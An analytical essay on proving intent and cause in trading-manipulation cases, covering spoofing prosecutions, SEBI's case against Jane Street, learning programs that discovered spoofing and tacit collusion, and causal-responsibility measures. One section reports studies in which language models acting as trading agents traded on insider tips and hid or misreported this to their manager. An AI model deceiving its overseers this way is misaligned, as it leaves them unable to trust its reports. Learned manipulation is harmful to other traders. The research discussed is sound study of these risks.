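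Thakkar's case shows how much design documents can prove. His client, Navinder Sarao, traded E-mini futures from west London, and US authorities partly blamed him for the crash of May 2010. In 2011 Sarao asked Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, for a program with a "back of book" function. On CME, increasing the size of an E-mini order moves it to the back of the queue at its price. Whenever another trader placed a big enough order at Sarao's price, the program changed the size of his order by one contract, say from 300 to 299 and next time back to 300. This kept other people's orders ahead of his.

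According to the Department of Justice, Sarao placed more than a thousand orders with this function. One of them, on 8 March 2013, offered 570 contracts worth about $43.9 million. An investigator could probably have worked out the rule from the order record, because an order that changes by one contract each time a large order joins the queue makes a very regular pattern. Sarao himself told Thakkar by e-mail that an earlier version "started to look a little strange", and asked for a higher threshold so that the changes would come less often.

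The rule is also strong evidence of Sarao's purpose. Traders who want their orders to fill compete for the front of the queue. A seller at the back trades only after buyers have taken everything ahead of him, often just before the price rises further, when he would have done better to wait. It is hard to think of a lawful strategy that would seek this out. A draft contract that Thakkar sent in January 2012 is more direct evidence, because it states that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders, meaning that he did not want them to fill.

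Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019) explains that the question at Thakkar's trial in 2019 was whether he had known what the software was for. The government told the jury that Thakkar was a self-proclaimed expert in trading technology who had worked closely with Sarao to refine the program. Thakkar replied that a programmer and businessman should not be criminally responsible for a client's trading. His company received $24,200 for the work, while Sarao made over $1 million with the program.

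The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial, for lack of evidence that he and Sarao had agreed on anything unlawful. The jury split 10 to 2 for acquittal on the remaining counts, of aiding and abetting spoofing. The government then dropped the case, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The same orders had helped to secure a guilty plea from Sarao, who placed them using the program Thakkar wrote. They were equally good evidence of what the program did in both cases, but they did not show what Thakkar knew.

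Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at UBS, went on trial in Connecticut in 2018. The judge had dismissed the spoofing counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, which left a single charge of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud. The government therefore had to prove that Flotron had agreed with somebody else to commit the fraud. Trading data could show large orders that he cancelled and small orders on the opposite side that filled, but not an agreement. A former colleague testified that he had learned to spoof by watching Flotron, but a trainee can learn that way without any agreement. The jury acquitted Flotron. Juries do not give reasons, so we cannot know from the verdict whether the jurors thought he had spoofed alone.

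### When a pattern is enough

Prosecutors can fairly reply that this is too much to ask. People who commit fraud seldom put it in writing, and courts in every field of law let juries infer intent from conduct. A jury could infer, for example, that a man who drove into the same rival's shop window six nights in a row did it on purpose. If a trader's orders make sense as deception and no other explanation is remotely plausible, a jury can find intent without a confession.

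The law accepts this in principle. The Seventh Circuit gave considerable weight to Coscia's fill rates and to the comparison with other traders when it reviewed the evidence against him. But Park also testified, so the case does not settle whether the figures alone would have been enough. The government did not rely on order data alone in any of the four criminal cases.

Civil and regulatory cases have a lower standard of proof, under which the regulator has to show only that manipulation is more likely than not. The CFTC's 2013 guidance lists a trader's pattern of activity and fill characteristics among the factors the agency will consider. India's Supreme Court took a similar position in 2016, in a case that SEBI, the Indian securities regulator, had brought against the broker Kishore Ajmera. The court held that when direct proof is missing, a regulator may infer manipulation from the surrounding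 facts, such as the volume and timing of the trades, if a reasonable person would draw that inference.

The difference between the standards can decide a case. In the last section's example, each cancellation as buyers came close to the large order multiplied the odds of spoofing by 18. If one in ten accounts with the suspicious pattern belongs to a spoofer, the odds start at 1 to 9. One such cancellation raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, which would satisfy the civil standard but should not satisfy a criminal jury. A second, if it is independent of the first, raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%. But if honest market makers cancel half the time instead of one time in twenty, the first cancellation raises the probability to only 17%. A pattern can be enough when investigators have good data on how honest traders behave at the moments that matter, as the Coscia prosecution partly did,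 but a lower standard of proof does not make up for lacking that data.

### SEBI and Jane Street

An unfinished case in India rests largely on trading data. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a share index. In its interim order, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), SEBI barred four of the firm's companies from the market and put their unlawful gains at about ₹48.4 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm had made about ₹365 billion ($4.3 billion) from trading in India between January 2023 and March 2025.

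The dispute is over why the firm bought and sold the shares. The orders at issue filled, so this is not a spoofing case, and nobody needs to ask whether the firm meant to cancel them.

The index, Nifty Bank, tracks the shares of twelve banks. Traders can bet on it with options. A call pays out if the index ends above a chosen level, called the strike, and a put pays out if it ends below. Someone who buys puts and sells calls gains when the index falls. To compare options with shares, SEBI converts an options position into its "cash equivalent", the amount of shares that would gain or lose about as much from a small move in the index.

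SEBI examined 17 January 2024 most closely. Nifty Bank options expired that day, and the index had opened more than 3% down after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, one of its largest members.

| Jane Street's trading | 09:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and related futures | Net purchases of ₹43.7 billion | Net sales of ₹53.7 billion |
| Bearish position in index options (cash equivalent) | Grew from ₹73.1 billion to ₹394.3 billion | Peaked at ₹466.2 billion at 13:53; the firm closed part and let the rest expire |

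The firm lost ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures it bought and resold, and made ₹7.3 billion on the index options. In most of the bank shares, it accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading during each half of the day.

SEBI reads this as a plan in two stages. In the morning the firm bought shares aggressively to hold the index up, which made calls more expensive and puts cheaper, and used those prices to build a bearish options position 7.3 times as large as its share purchases. In the afternoon it sold the shares to push the index down, and the options paid out. SEBI argues that the share trading made no economic sense on its own, because anyone who buys and sells so much in one day should expect to lose money. It concludes "by preponderance of probability" that the firm knew in the morning that it would sell in the afternoon. The trading data show that the firm sold, but SEBI has to infer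 the earlier plan from the later trades, much as one would infer from a canceled order that the trader had intended to cancel it.

To show that the buying was aggressive, SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about ₹990, the differences totaled plus ₹1,653 for the firm's purchases and minus ₹1,659 for everyone else's trades. For the index, the firm's morning share purchases totaled plus 49,048 points, more than the level of the index itself.

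These totals do not measure how far the firm moved the price. Suppose a buyer pays ₹100.05, a seller then accepts ₹100.00, and they repeat this a thousand times. SEBI's method credits the buyer with plus ₹50 and the seller with minus ₹50, although the price ends where it started. The totals do show that Jane Street was usually willing to pay the higher price to buy at once, as a manipulator or any other trader in a hurry would be.

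Jane Street says it was doing conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Index arbitrage means buying the shares in an index when they are cheap compared with its options or futures, selling the options or futures, and earning the difference as the prices come together. In an August 2024 letter to SEBI, the firm said its trades served to "remove unwanted delta". Delta measures how much a position's value changes when the index moves. SEBI called such statements bland.

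Option prices that SEBI printed in its own order give the arbitrage reading some support. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike amounts to agreeing to buy the index at that strike. The options therefore imply a level for the index, equal to the strike plus the call price minus the put price. At the end of the first minute of trading, the call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the put 144.90, which implies an index level of 47,335. The index calculated from the shares stood at 46,814. Options were thus about 520 points too dear, or the shares too cheap, and an arbitrageur would have sold the first and bought the second. Jane Street did both. The gap had narrowed to 118 points by the end of the 09:18 minute and to 10 points four minutes later, as the index rose and the price of the call fell. (This assumes that the firm could have traded in size at the printed prices.)

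Arbitrage also explains some of what SEBI found suspicious. One side of an arbitrage often loses money, so a loss on the shares is weak evidence of what the trader intended. An arbitrageur who has sold expiring options needs to sell his shares by the close, or he will hold them with nothing to offset their risk. His trading will naturally be heaviest on expiry days.

The sizes are much harder to explain as arbitrage. A full arbitrage would match each rupee of options sold with a rupee of shares bought, but the firm bought only about ₹14 of shares for every ₹100 it added to its bearish position. Total trading in the twelve banks' shares that day was ₹292 billion, so the firm could hardly have bought enough to match. That might explain why it bought so few shares, but not why it sold so many options. Nearly three quarters of the growth in the bearish position also came after 09:22, when the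 gap had almost closed, although it may have reopened later. Even a 500-point gap on ₹43.7 billion of shares is worth less than ₹0.5 billion, so most of the ₹7.3 billion probably came from the fall in the index.

The timing of the sales also counts against the firm. The firm began selling shares at 11:49, while its bearish options position was still growing. A trader who wants to offset a bearish position needs to keep his shares, and selling them made the firm's overall position more bearish.

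So arbitrage seems to explain the first few minutes well, but not the whole day. Manipulation is one alternative. Another is that the firm may have expected the index to keep falling after HDFC Bank's results, and it is legal to bet on that, even on a very large scale. Evidence from inside the firm would settle the matter: its forecast for the index that morning, the size of position its programs were set to reach, and whether anyone had planned the afternoon's sales before the morning's purchases.

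SEBI also notes that the pattern recurred, but its choice of days weakens the point. It ranked trading days by the firm's profit on Nifty Bank options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 on which options expired. It narrowed these to 17 and added one from an earlier review. On 15 of the 18 it found the same two stages, and on the other three it found heavy one-way trading near the close. SEBI stresses that profit is not evidence of wrongdoing and that it used profit only to choose which days to study. But this method would probably have left out days on which the firm traded in the same way and lost money on its options. If there were many such days, the strategy would look more like a risky bet and less like a dependable way to control the index.

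### The tribunal hearings of October 2026

The trading ban ended later in July 2025, after Jane Street paid the disputed sum into escrow. The firm then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's documents. In September 2026, it told the tribunal that SEBI's and the exchange's own examinations had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

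Jane Street's counsel denied the allegations before the tribunal on 5 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). He argued, among other things, that bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the firm's trades. ICICI Bank did fall by ₹6.45 on the morning of 17 January while the firm was buying. This is weak evidence about intent, since an attempt to hold a price up can fail, and the shares might have fallen further without the purchases.

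SEBI's counsel replied the next day that the firm should explain how and why it had traded instead of asking for more papers. He said the interim order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could satisfy SEBI that it had not manipulated the market. Business Standard reported that SEBI had already handed over more than 10 gigabytes of data. SEBI called the amount the firm wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026).

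SEBI had the trading data, with account names, and had analysed some of it minute by minute. It still wanted the firm to supply its reasons. Asking the firm makes some sense, because only Jane Street knows what its programs were trying to do. But it is hard for an accused firm to prove its innocence when the regulator has treated its explanation as bland and the order data fit more than one explanation. Jane Street could disclose its strategy in detail, but it has a commercial reason to keep it secret. SEBI began its examination in April 2024 after press reports of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its trading strategies in India without permission.

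Jane Street asked for trade logs with prices, quantities and time stamps, as well as SEBI's correspondence with the exchange and complaints that the regulator had received. SEBI said that it had provided the logs and removed only the counterparties' names, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI considers the counterparties irrelevant because it does not allege that any of them colluded with the firm. But their identities could matter to SEBI's theory that the firm misled small investors into trading options at false prices. That theory would be weaker if most of those who bought the firm's calls that morning were professional firms with their own pricing models.

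The tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and no ruling had been reported by early December. Even a ruling for Jane Street would decide only which records the firm may see. SEBI said its investigation was still under way.

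## Whether a program that learned its strategy can have intent

SEBI has asked Jane Street to explain how and why it traded, on the assumption that somebody at the firm knows. If a program learned its strategy by trial and error, there may be nobody who can explain its trades, because the builder chose what to reward and the program learned which orders earned the reward.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a program that learned its strategy into a simulated share market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred bid and offered at random around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 traded when the price strayed from such an estimate, and ten fast traders predicted the next price move from the balance of bids and offers in the order book. The program's reward was the money it made or lost each time it closed a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.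 It could buy at once, bid for a fixed quantity slightly below the market price, refresh that bid, cancel it, sell, or do nothing.

Byrd had also written a spoofer by hand. It bought shares, bid for more just below the market, waited for other traders to push the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. A neural network trained to recognise this pattern scored the learning program's orders 0.755 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.842 for hand-written spoofing rules. At the most profitable bid size, the program made about $121,000 a day. A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing made about $405 a day and scored almost zero.

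Byrd did not tell the program to spoof, but gave it the same actions that the hand-written rules used. The program only had to discover how to combine them.

### Four meanings of "the algorithm's intent"

A trading program's "intent" can mean the purpose of the person who deployed it, the objective its builder trained it on, a goal represented inside it, or the effect its behaviour tends to have. Suppose a small firm trains Byrd's program and runs it on a real exchange.

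| Meaning | Answer for this program | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's purpose | To make money, with no plan to deceive anyone | Messages, instructions, what staff knew |
| Training objective | Realised profit minus a charge per message | Training code |
| Goal inside the program | Estimates of future profit, with nothing about other traders' beliefs | The learned numbers |
| Tendency of its behaviour | To make other traders pay more for shares it is about to sell | Order records and tests of how others react |

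A deployer's intent can change while the program stays the same. She might run it for a month expecting honest profits, without knowing that software can learn to spoof. Then her compliance officer shows her a chart of the cancelled bids, and she leaves the program running for a second month. She still only wants to make money, but she now knows that the program will cancel the bids and why those bids make money. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case about the second month, although the orders look the same in both months.

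The training objective is probably the easiest of the four to look up, but it reveals very little about intent. Byrd's restricted program had the same objective and never spoofed, because it had no way to leave a bid in the book and cancel it. An investigator also couldn't safely infer the objective from the orders, because inverse reinforcement learning might well return a reward for displaying large bids instead.

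Byrd's program is simple enough to read in full. It describes its situation with seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares and whether it has unfilled orders, so there are at most 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 situations. For each situation, it stores an estimate of the profit that will follow from each of six actions, 768 estimates in all, and it favours the actions with the highest estimates. None of these numbers represents what another trader believes, so it is hard to find among them a goal of deceiving anyone.

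It is less clear whether the program has an intent to cancel. When it places a bid, it has not yet selected the cancellation. It does that later, from a different row of the table, once the situation changes. But its estimate of the value of bidding is based on what followed earlier bids, which were profitable because the program usually sold its shares and cancelled the bids before they filled. Byrd suspects that the program's rare but very large losses came from bids that filled by accident. A bid worth placing only if it does not fill is quite close to the Seventh Circuit's description of a spoofer's order.

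Order records come closest to showing what effects the behaviour tends to have. When the program used bids of 2,500 shares, nine of the ten fast traders lost an average of about $757,000 a day each, compared with about $1,800 when the restricted program took part. Honest orders have side effects too, since traders also react to a pension fund's bid. But the pension fund would bid even if nobody reacted, whereas training preserved the program's learned bids because other traders reacted to them. To establish that this was the reason, an investigator would need to know what the program would have learned in a market that ignored its orders.

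### Programs that learned to push prices

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) made that comparison in an early experiment. It used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best candidates in each generation and mixes and randomly alters them to make the next. Each candidate was a list of 800 choices to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm tried 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations, running each list in a simulated market of 900 investors, for a total of 15 million simulated markets.

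The best list bought heavily near the start, which raised the price. Investors who follow trends raised it further, and the list then sold at the higher price. Mizuta had not described this or any other strategy to the algorithm. When the search ran with prices that did not respond to the list's own trades, as when a firm tests a strategy on historical data, the best list mostly bought shares that were below their fair value.

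The winning list is only 800 choices and takes no inputs, so nobody could find a goal inside it. Its trades were still manipulative in effect, and the comparison shows that they depended on moving the price. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, in a market that repeated exactly every time. The maximum weight investors could give to past price moves was also 100 times the maximum for fair value, which probably made them easy to influence. One success shows that a search can find manipulation by itself, but not how often this would happen.

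A recent follow-up, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), examines how much data such learning needs. In its simulated market, a trade of v units permanently moves the price in proportion to v<sup>0.1</sup>, so a large trade moves it little more than a small one. Twenty purchases of one unit then raise the price almost 15 times as far as a single sale of 20 units lowers it. A reinforcement learning program that was not given this formula learned in 500 practice rounds to buy in 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. At moderate volatility, it did better than a method that had the right formula but had to estimate its constants from data.

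The same study is somewhat reassuring. At the volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues had estimated from Microsoft's shares, the program made no statistically significant profit in 1,000 tests, and neither did the best strategy that the researchers could compute with full knowledge of the market. In both cases, random price movements were much larger than the gain from pushing the price.

The owner's risk settings may affect how often a learning program spoofs. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that a learning market maker's best strategy is to spoof more often as it tolerates more risk on the shares it holds. A firm might raise that tolerance for ordinary business reasons and get more spoofing as a result.

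### Collusion without an agreement

Programs can also learn to compete less with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulation of two programs that were both given an asset's true value. When the asset is cheap, buying is profitable, but heavy buying raises the price and reduces the profit for both. They earn more if both buy less, although either could briefly gain by buying more. The programs learned separately and could not communicate. Their only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price.

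With little random trading by others, the two programs learned to limit their own trading. They earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, roughly three quarters of the way from competitive profits to those of a perfect cartel. Dou and colleagues then forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. Both programs traded heavily in the next period and earned less than usual, much as members of a cartel might punish a cheat with a price war. When the researchers removed the previous price from the inputs, neither program could detect heavier trading by the other, and the extra profit fell to zero.

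With a lot of random trading, the programs again earned more than competitive profits, but now the other program did not react to the forced deviation at all. It avoided heavy orders because of a learning error. A heavy order sometimes coincides with random orders in the same direction and loses a lot of money. The program then estimates that heavy orders earn little and seldom tries them again, so it does not learn that they are usually profitable. Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes something similar in programs that set prices, which stop exploring too soon and settle on prices that are not competitive.

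In both of these markets, the training objective was profit and the effect was weaker competition. The markets differed in how a program would respond if the other program traded more aggressively. Unless that happens, the order records from both markets show only cautious trading. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) adds that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding, because that depends on how several firms' agents behave together.

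Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, turned the forced deviation into a general test. They copy a running market along with its future random numbers, make one program cheat in the copy, and compare its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. In their version of the trading market, the type of program Dou and colleagues used held back its trading, but the rival never reacted to cheating, which would have been profitable. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Dou and colleagues had found that punishment requires investors who are indifferent to news, and the new market had no equivalent.

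Tran and Yu also trained small language models in a price-setting game. Some practised against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that undercut them. Paired with copies of themselves, both groups could earn the same cartel-level profits. Only the models that had practised against the undercutter could punish a price cut, and they did so in four of nine training runs. Prices and profits would not have shown this difference.

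Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word for behavior that, by the researchers' own account, involves no agreement, communication or intent. This objection seems right about the learning error, where each program trades too cautiously. It is less convincing where one program punishes another for trading more aggressively, because the threat of punishment is what holds a cartel together, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

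### An insider trade with a false explanation

Byrd's table could not represent other people's beliefs, but a large language model can write about what its manager knows. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, play Alpha, an AI investment manager at a fictional firm. Alpha received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It bought the shares, then reported the trade to its manager, Amy, without revealing the tip. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt did not tell the model to lie, but that the wording of its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades, greatly affected how often it traded on the tip.

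The order record of this episode would show an ordinary purchase. A regulator might notice that it came shortly before a merger announcement, but some people buy at such moments by luck. The evidence of wrongdoing is in the message Alpha received and the report it wrote, which are not part of an order record.

GPT-4 may have intended to deceive Amy, or it may only have written what a dishonest trader in a story would write. Shkolnikov recreated the setting with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favoured a false "No" when asked whether it had received non-public information. When the prompt said that Amy did not know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when it said that she already knew, even with no money at stake. The size of the effect depended heavily on the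 wording of the question (for Gemma, 59 points with a positive wording and 8 with a negative one).

A model that simply tended to answer "No" would have done so whatever Amy knew. The difference is therefore evidence that something inside these models responds to whether an answer can mislead. Their behaviour does not fit the simple explanation that they were pursuing profit. In an exploratory test, telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 points when concealment forfeited them.

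Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown that a model's deceptive objective was its own, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. That standard is too strict for legal purposes. A salesman who lies to win a bonus his employer devised still lies on purpose, and nobody asks whether his wish for money came from him. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside.

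More recent experiments give mixed evidence on how common such behaviour is. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports a case in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, traded on the tip, presented the trade as the result of further analysis and told its manager that it had been lucky. By contrast, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, found very little lying in a simulated trading firm where language model agents reported their positions to a manager. The traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report could gain them nothing, and in 4 of 1,200 when it could affect how much capital they received. But the experiment used a single model and did not establish that lying would have benefited the traders, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave when they have a stronger incentive to lie.

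### Who should answer for the trades

On CME, each order message identifies the person or team responsible for it, so there is usually someone to hold accountable. The dispute is about what they must have known or done to be held accountable.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that the tests the law relies on fail when AI is opaque. If nobody can tell how a program reaches its decisions, it is hard to show that its owner intended a particular trade. Mizuta cites a similar worry from the legal writer Gregory Scopino that, under US rules, someone who builds a trading program without meaning to manipulate the market may escape responsibility when the program manipulates it anyway, leaving nobody accountable.

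However, anyone can read all 768 numbers in Byrd's program, and it is still unclear whether they amount to intent, so opacity is not always the obstacle. People are opaque too, but Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never a simple description of what goes on in a mind, and that courts routinely infer it from conduct or impute it. A program is even easier to study than a human defendant in one respect. Tran and Yu's test can roughly put a program back into a past situation and change what the other traders do, which nobody can do with Michael Coscia and the autumn of 2011.

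It is difficult to infer a program's intent from its conduct because such inferences rely on knowing what people usually want and how they usually go wrong. A jury can assume that a trader who repeatedly holds back alongside his rival has a reason, but a learning program may hold back because of a few unlucky trades early in its training.

Some would therefore lower the required state of mind to recklessness, which in criminal law usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. For spoofing, this would require a rule change, because reckless trading is not a violation under the CFTC's guidance. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by a learning program may currently be lawful. Mizuta's comparison suggests that the way a firm trained its program would matter as evidence. A firm has good reason to expect that its program might learn to move prices if it trains the program in a simulator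 where prices respond to its orders, or if the program continues to learn from live trading. It has less reason to expect this if it trains the program only on historical prices. However, a recklessness standard could let a firm avoid liability through ignorance, since a firm that never tests its program may never become aware of the risk.

A negligence standard avoids this problem because it compares a firm's conduct with what a careful firm would have done. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) takes a position of this type, in which the law would judge each actor by how responsibly it behaved given what it knew of the system's tendencies. As a precaution, Byrd suggests training programs with a spoofing detector. In one version, the detector reduced the reward when the program's recent orders resembled spoofing, and in the other it made the suspicious action less likely. The average detector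 score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 in the first version and 0.043 in the second, and the program still earned $20,000 to $22,000 a day.

Byrd concludes that these programs had learned not to spoof, which may be too generous. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest programs, and most of the fast traders still lost more than $80,000 a day each. The programs may have found a lawful strategy that the simpler ones could not carry out, or they may have learned a form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only what the detector recognises. A firm that took this precaution would have a good defence against a charge of negligence, even if its program went on misleading other traders.

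Another option is to judge conduct or its effects instead of states of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin warn that making liability depend on intention might shield the use of AI from it, because current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. They would use objective standards, which many areas of law already apply to people. This would close the gap that Scopino described, and a firm could no longer benefit from knowing little about its own program.

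The main risk is that such a rule would punish harmless strategies. The market maker in the 10:40 example placed and cancelled the same orders as the spoofer, so a rule based on the pattern alone would catch both, and market makers might respond by posting fewer or worse quotes. Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes in real markets. The detector Byrd chose to guide the programs wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest sequences of 20 actions. At that rate, the 243.8 billion quotes on a median day in US listed options, divided into sequences of 20, would produce nearly 870,000 false alarms. Byrd's simulation also left out dealers hedging private deals, who would be harder to tell from spoofers.

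A rule based on harm would catch fewer innocent traders, but harm is not simple to measure either. In Byrd's market the learned spoofing hurt the ten fast traders and left the thousand slower ones better off on average, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them. A regulator would also have to prove that the price would not have moved in the same way without the program's orders.

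## What it means for an order to cause a price move

To prove that a price would not have moved without a program's orders, a regulator has to support a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The order record provides only indirect evidence about such claims, by showing how traders usually behave.

People who argue about crashes use "cause" in several senses, and a trader can be a cause in one sense but not another.

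- An order is a but-for cause of a price fall if the fall would not have happened without it. This is the standard legal test.
- An order is a sufficient cause if it would have brought the price down whatever the other traders did.
- An order is a contributing cause if it belongs to a group of orders that was large enough to bring the price down, and the group would have been too small without it. (The legal scholar Richard Wright's version is the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".)
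- A price fall is foreseeable if the trader could reasonably have expected it when he placed the order. A trader can therefore cause a crash that he could not have foreseen.

### Three sellers

Suppose a contract's price collapses at the end of any minute in which traders sell more than 100 units in total. Traders A, B and C each sell 60 units in the same minute, for a total of 180, and the price collapses.

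Without A, the other two would still have sold 120 units, enough to collapse the price, so A is not a but-for cause. Neither is B or C. Each can truthfully tell a court that the price would have collapsed anyway, even though it would not have collapsed if all three had stayed out. None of them is a sufficient cause either, since 60 units are too few. But any two of them together sold enough, and neither of the two could have caused the collapse alone, so all three are contributing causes.

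The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a formal definition of causation that handles such cases. The analyst writes equations for how each event depends on the others, changes one or more events, and recalculates the outcome. In the version Halpern (2015) set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, the analyst may keep any other events as they actually were. A group of events is a cause if changing the whole group would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of it would not. Here A and B together are a cause, as are A and C, and B and C. Each seller alone is only "part of a cause". Under two earlier versions of the definition, each seller alone is a cause. The answer therefore depends on the definition used, and Beckers (2021) counts twelve distinct formal definitions in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*.

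These verdicts are yes or no, but investigators often want to know how much each trader contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If a candidate wins 11–0, each of his voters has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the election. Each of the three sellers has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other seller would have to stay out.

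Those figures add up to more than one, so they cannot be used to split a bill. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can. Let the sellers arrive one at a time, give the whole collapse to whoever takes the total above 100, and average over every possible order of arrival. Three sellers can arrive in six orders. The second to arrive always tips the market, and each seller comes second in two of the six, so each gets a third. In general, if n traders take part and v(S) is the outcome when only the group S trades, trader i's share is

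φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. The shares add up to the total effect, and traders who make the same difference to every group get the same share. But a share of one third does not mean that a third of the collapse would have disappeared without A. In this example none of it would have.

### The same record with a different rule

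Now suppose that C's program sells 60 units whenever it detects A selling. A, B and C place the same orders at the same times as before, and the price collapses. But without A, C would not have sold either, and the price would have held because only B's 60 units would have been sold. A is now a but-for cause of the collapse, while B and C still are not.

The order record is identical in both versions, so it cannot settle the verdict on A, which depends on C's decision logic.

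| Measure | C decides independently | C copies A |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | None | A |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Each is part of a cause | A is a cause; B and C are parts of one |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | A 1, B 1/2, C 1/2 |
| Shapley share if C may react | 1/3 each | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 |
| Shapley share if C's sale is fixed | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

The Shapley division has two rows because the analyst has to decide what C does in a group without A. If C follows its rule, it sells nothing there, and A's arrival triggers the price move in four of the six possible sequences. If the analyst keeps C's recorded sale in the group, the shares return to a third each, and C's copying has no effect on the result.

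Identifying a but-for cause also requires knowing C's rule quite precisely. If C copies anyone who sells, B's sale would have triggered C's sale even without A, and again nobody is a but-for cause. Data from other days can help. If C sells 60 units at this time every day, it is probably not copying A. If C sells only on days when A does, it may be copying A, or both may be reacting to the same news, in which case C would have sold without A too.

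Halpern (2014) accepts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. He regards this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. That seems right, but it is little help to an investigator whose data fit both models.

A's total effect cannot be found by simply adding what its own 60 units did to what it did by setting off C. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) show why in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. If A's units are removed but C's sale stays in place, 120 units remain. If A's units stay but C acts as though A had not sold, 120 units also remain. Neither change has an effect alone, but together they prevent the collapse. The correct formula takes the effect of changing only the other traders' reactions,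 then adds the further effect of removing the order once those reactions have changed. In this example the first part is zero and the second is the entire collapse. If the analyst instead removes the order first and then changes the reactions, the entire effect appears to come from C's reaction.

### What timing and foresight add

Order records do settle some disputes about cause. Suppose that C decides independently and that the price reacts as soon as sales pass 100 units, instead of at the end of the minute. A sells after 5 seconds, B after 20 and C after 40. The price collapses on B's sale, so C's sale came too late to cause the collapse, although it would have triggered one if A or B had not sold. Halpern discusses a well-known example with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later.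 His definition gives the natural answer, that only the first throw caused the bottle to break, because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the second rock never hit it. To apply the same reasoning to C, the analyst needs only the sequence of trades, which is in the order record.

The example also shows that the answer depends on how she describes the outcome. Without A the price would still have collapsed, but 20 seconds later. A is therefore a but-for cause of a collapse at 20 seconds, but not of a collapse during that minute.

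Judging foreseeability requires different information, about what a person knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility he should have expected to bear, given what he knew. Halpern adds that what the person should have known may matter more in legal arguments. He gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds live bullets and the marksmen don't know which. The man with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

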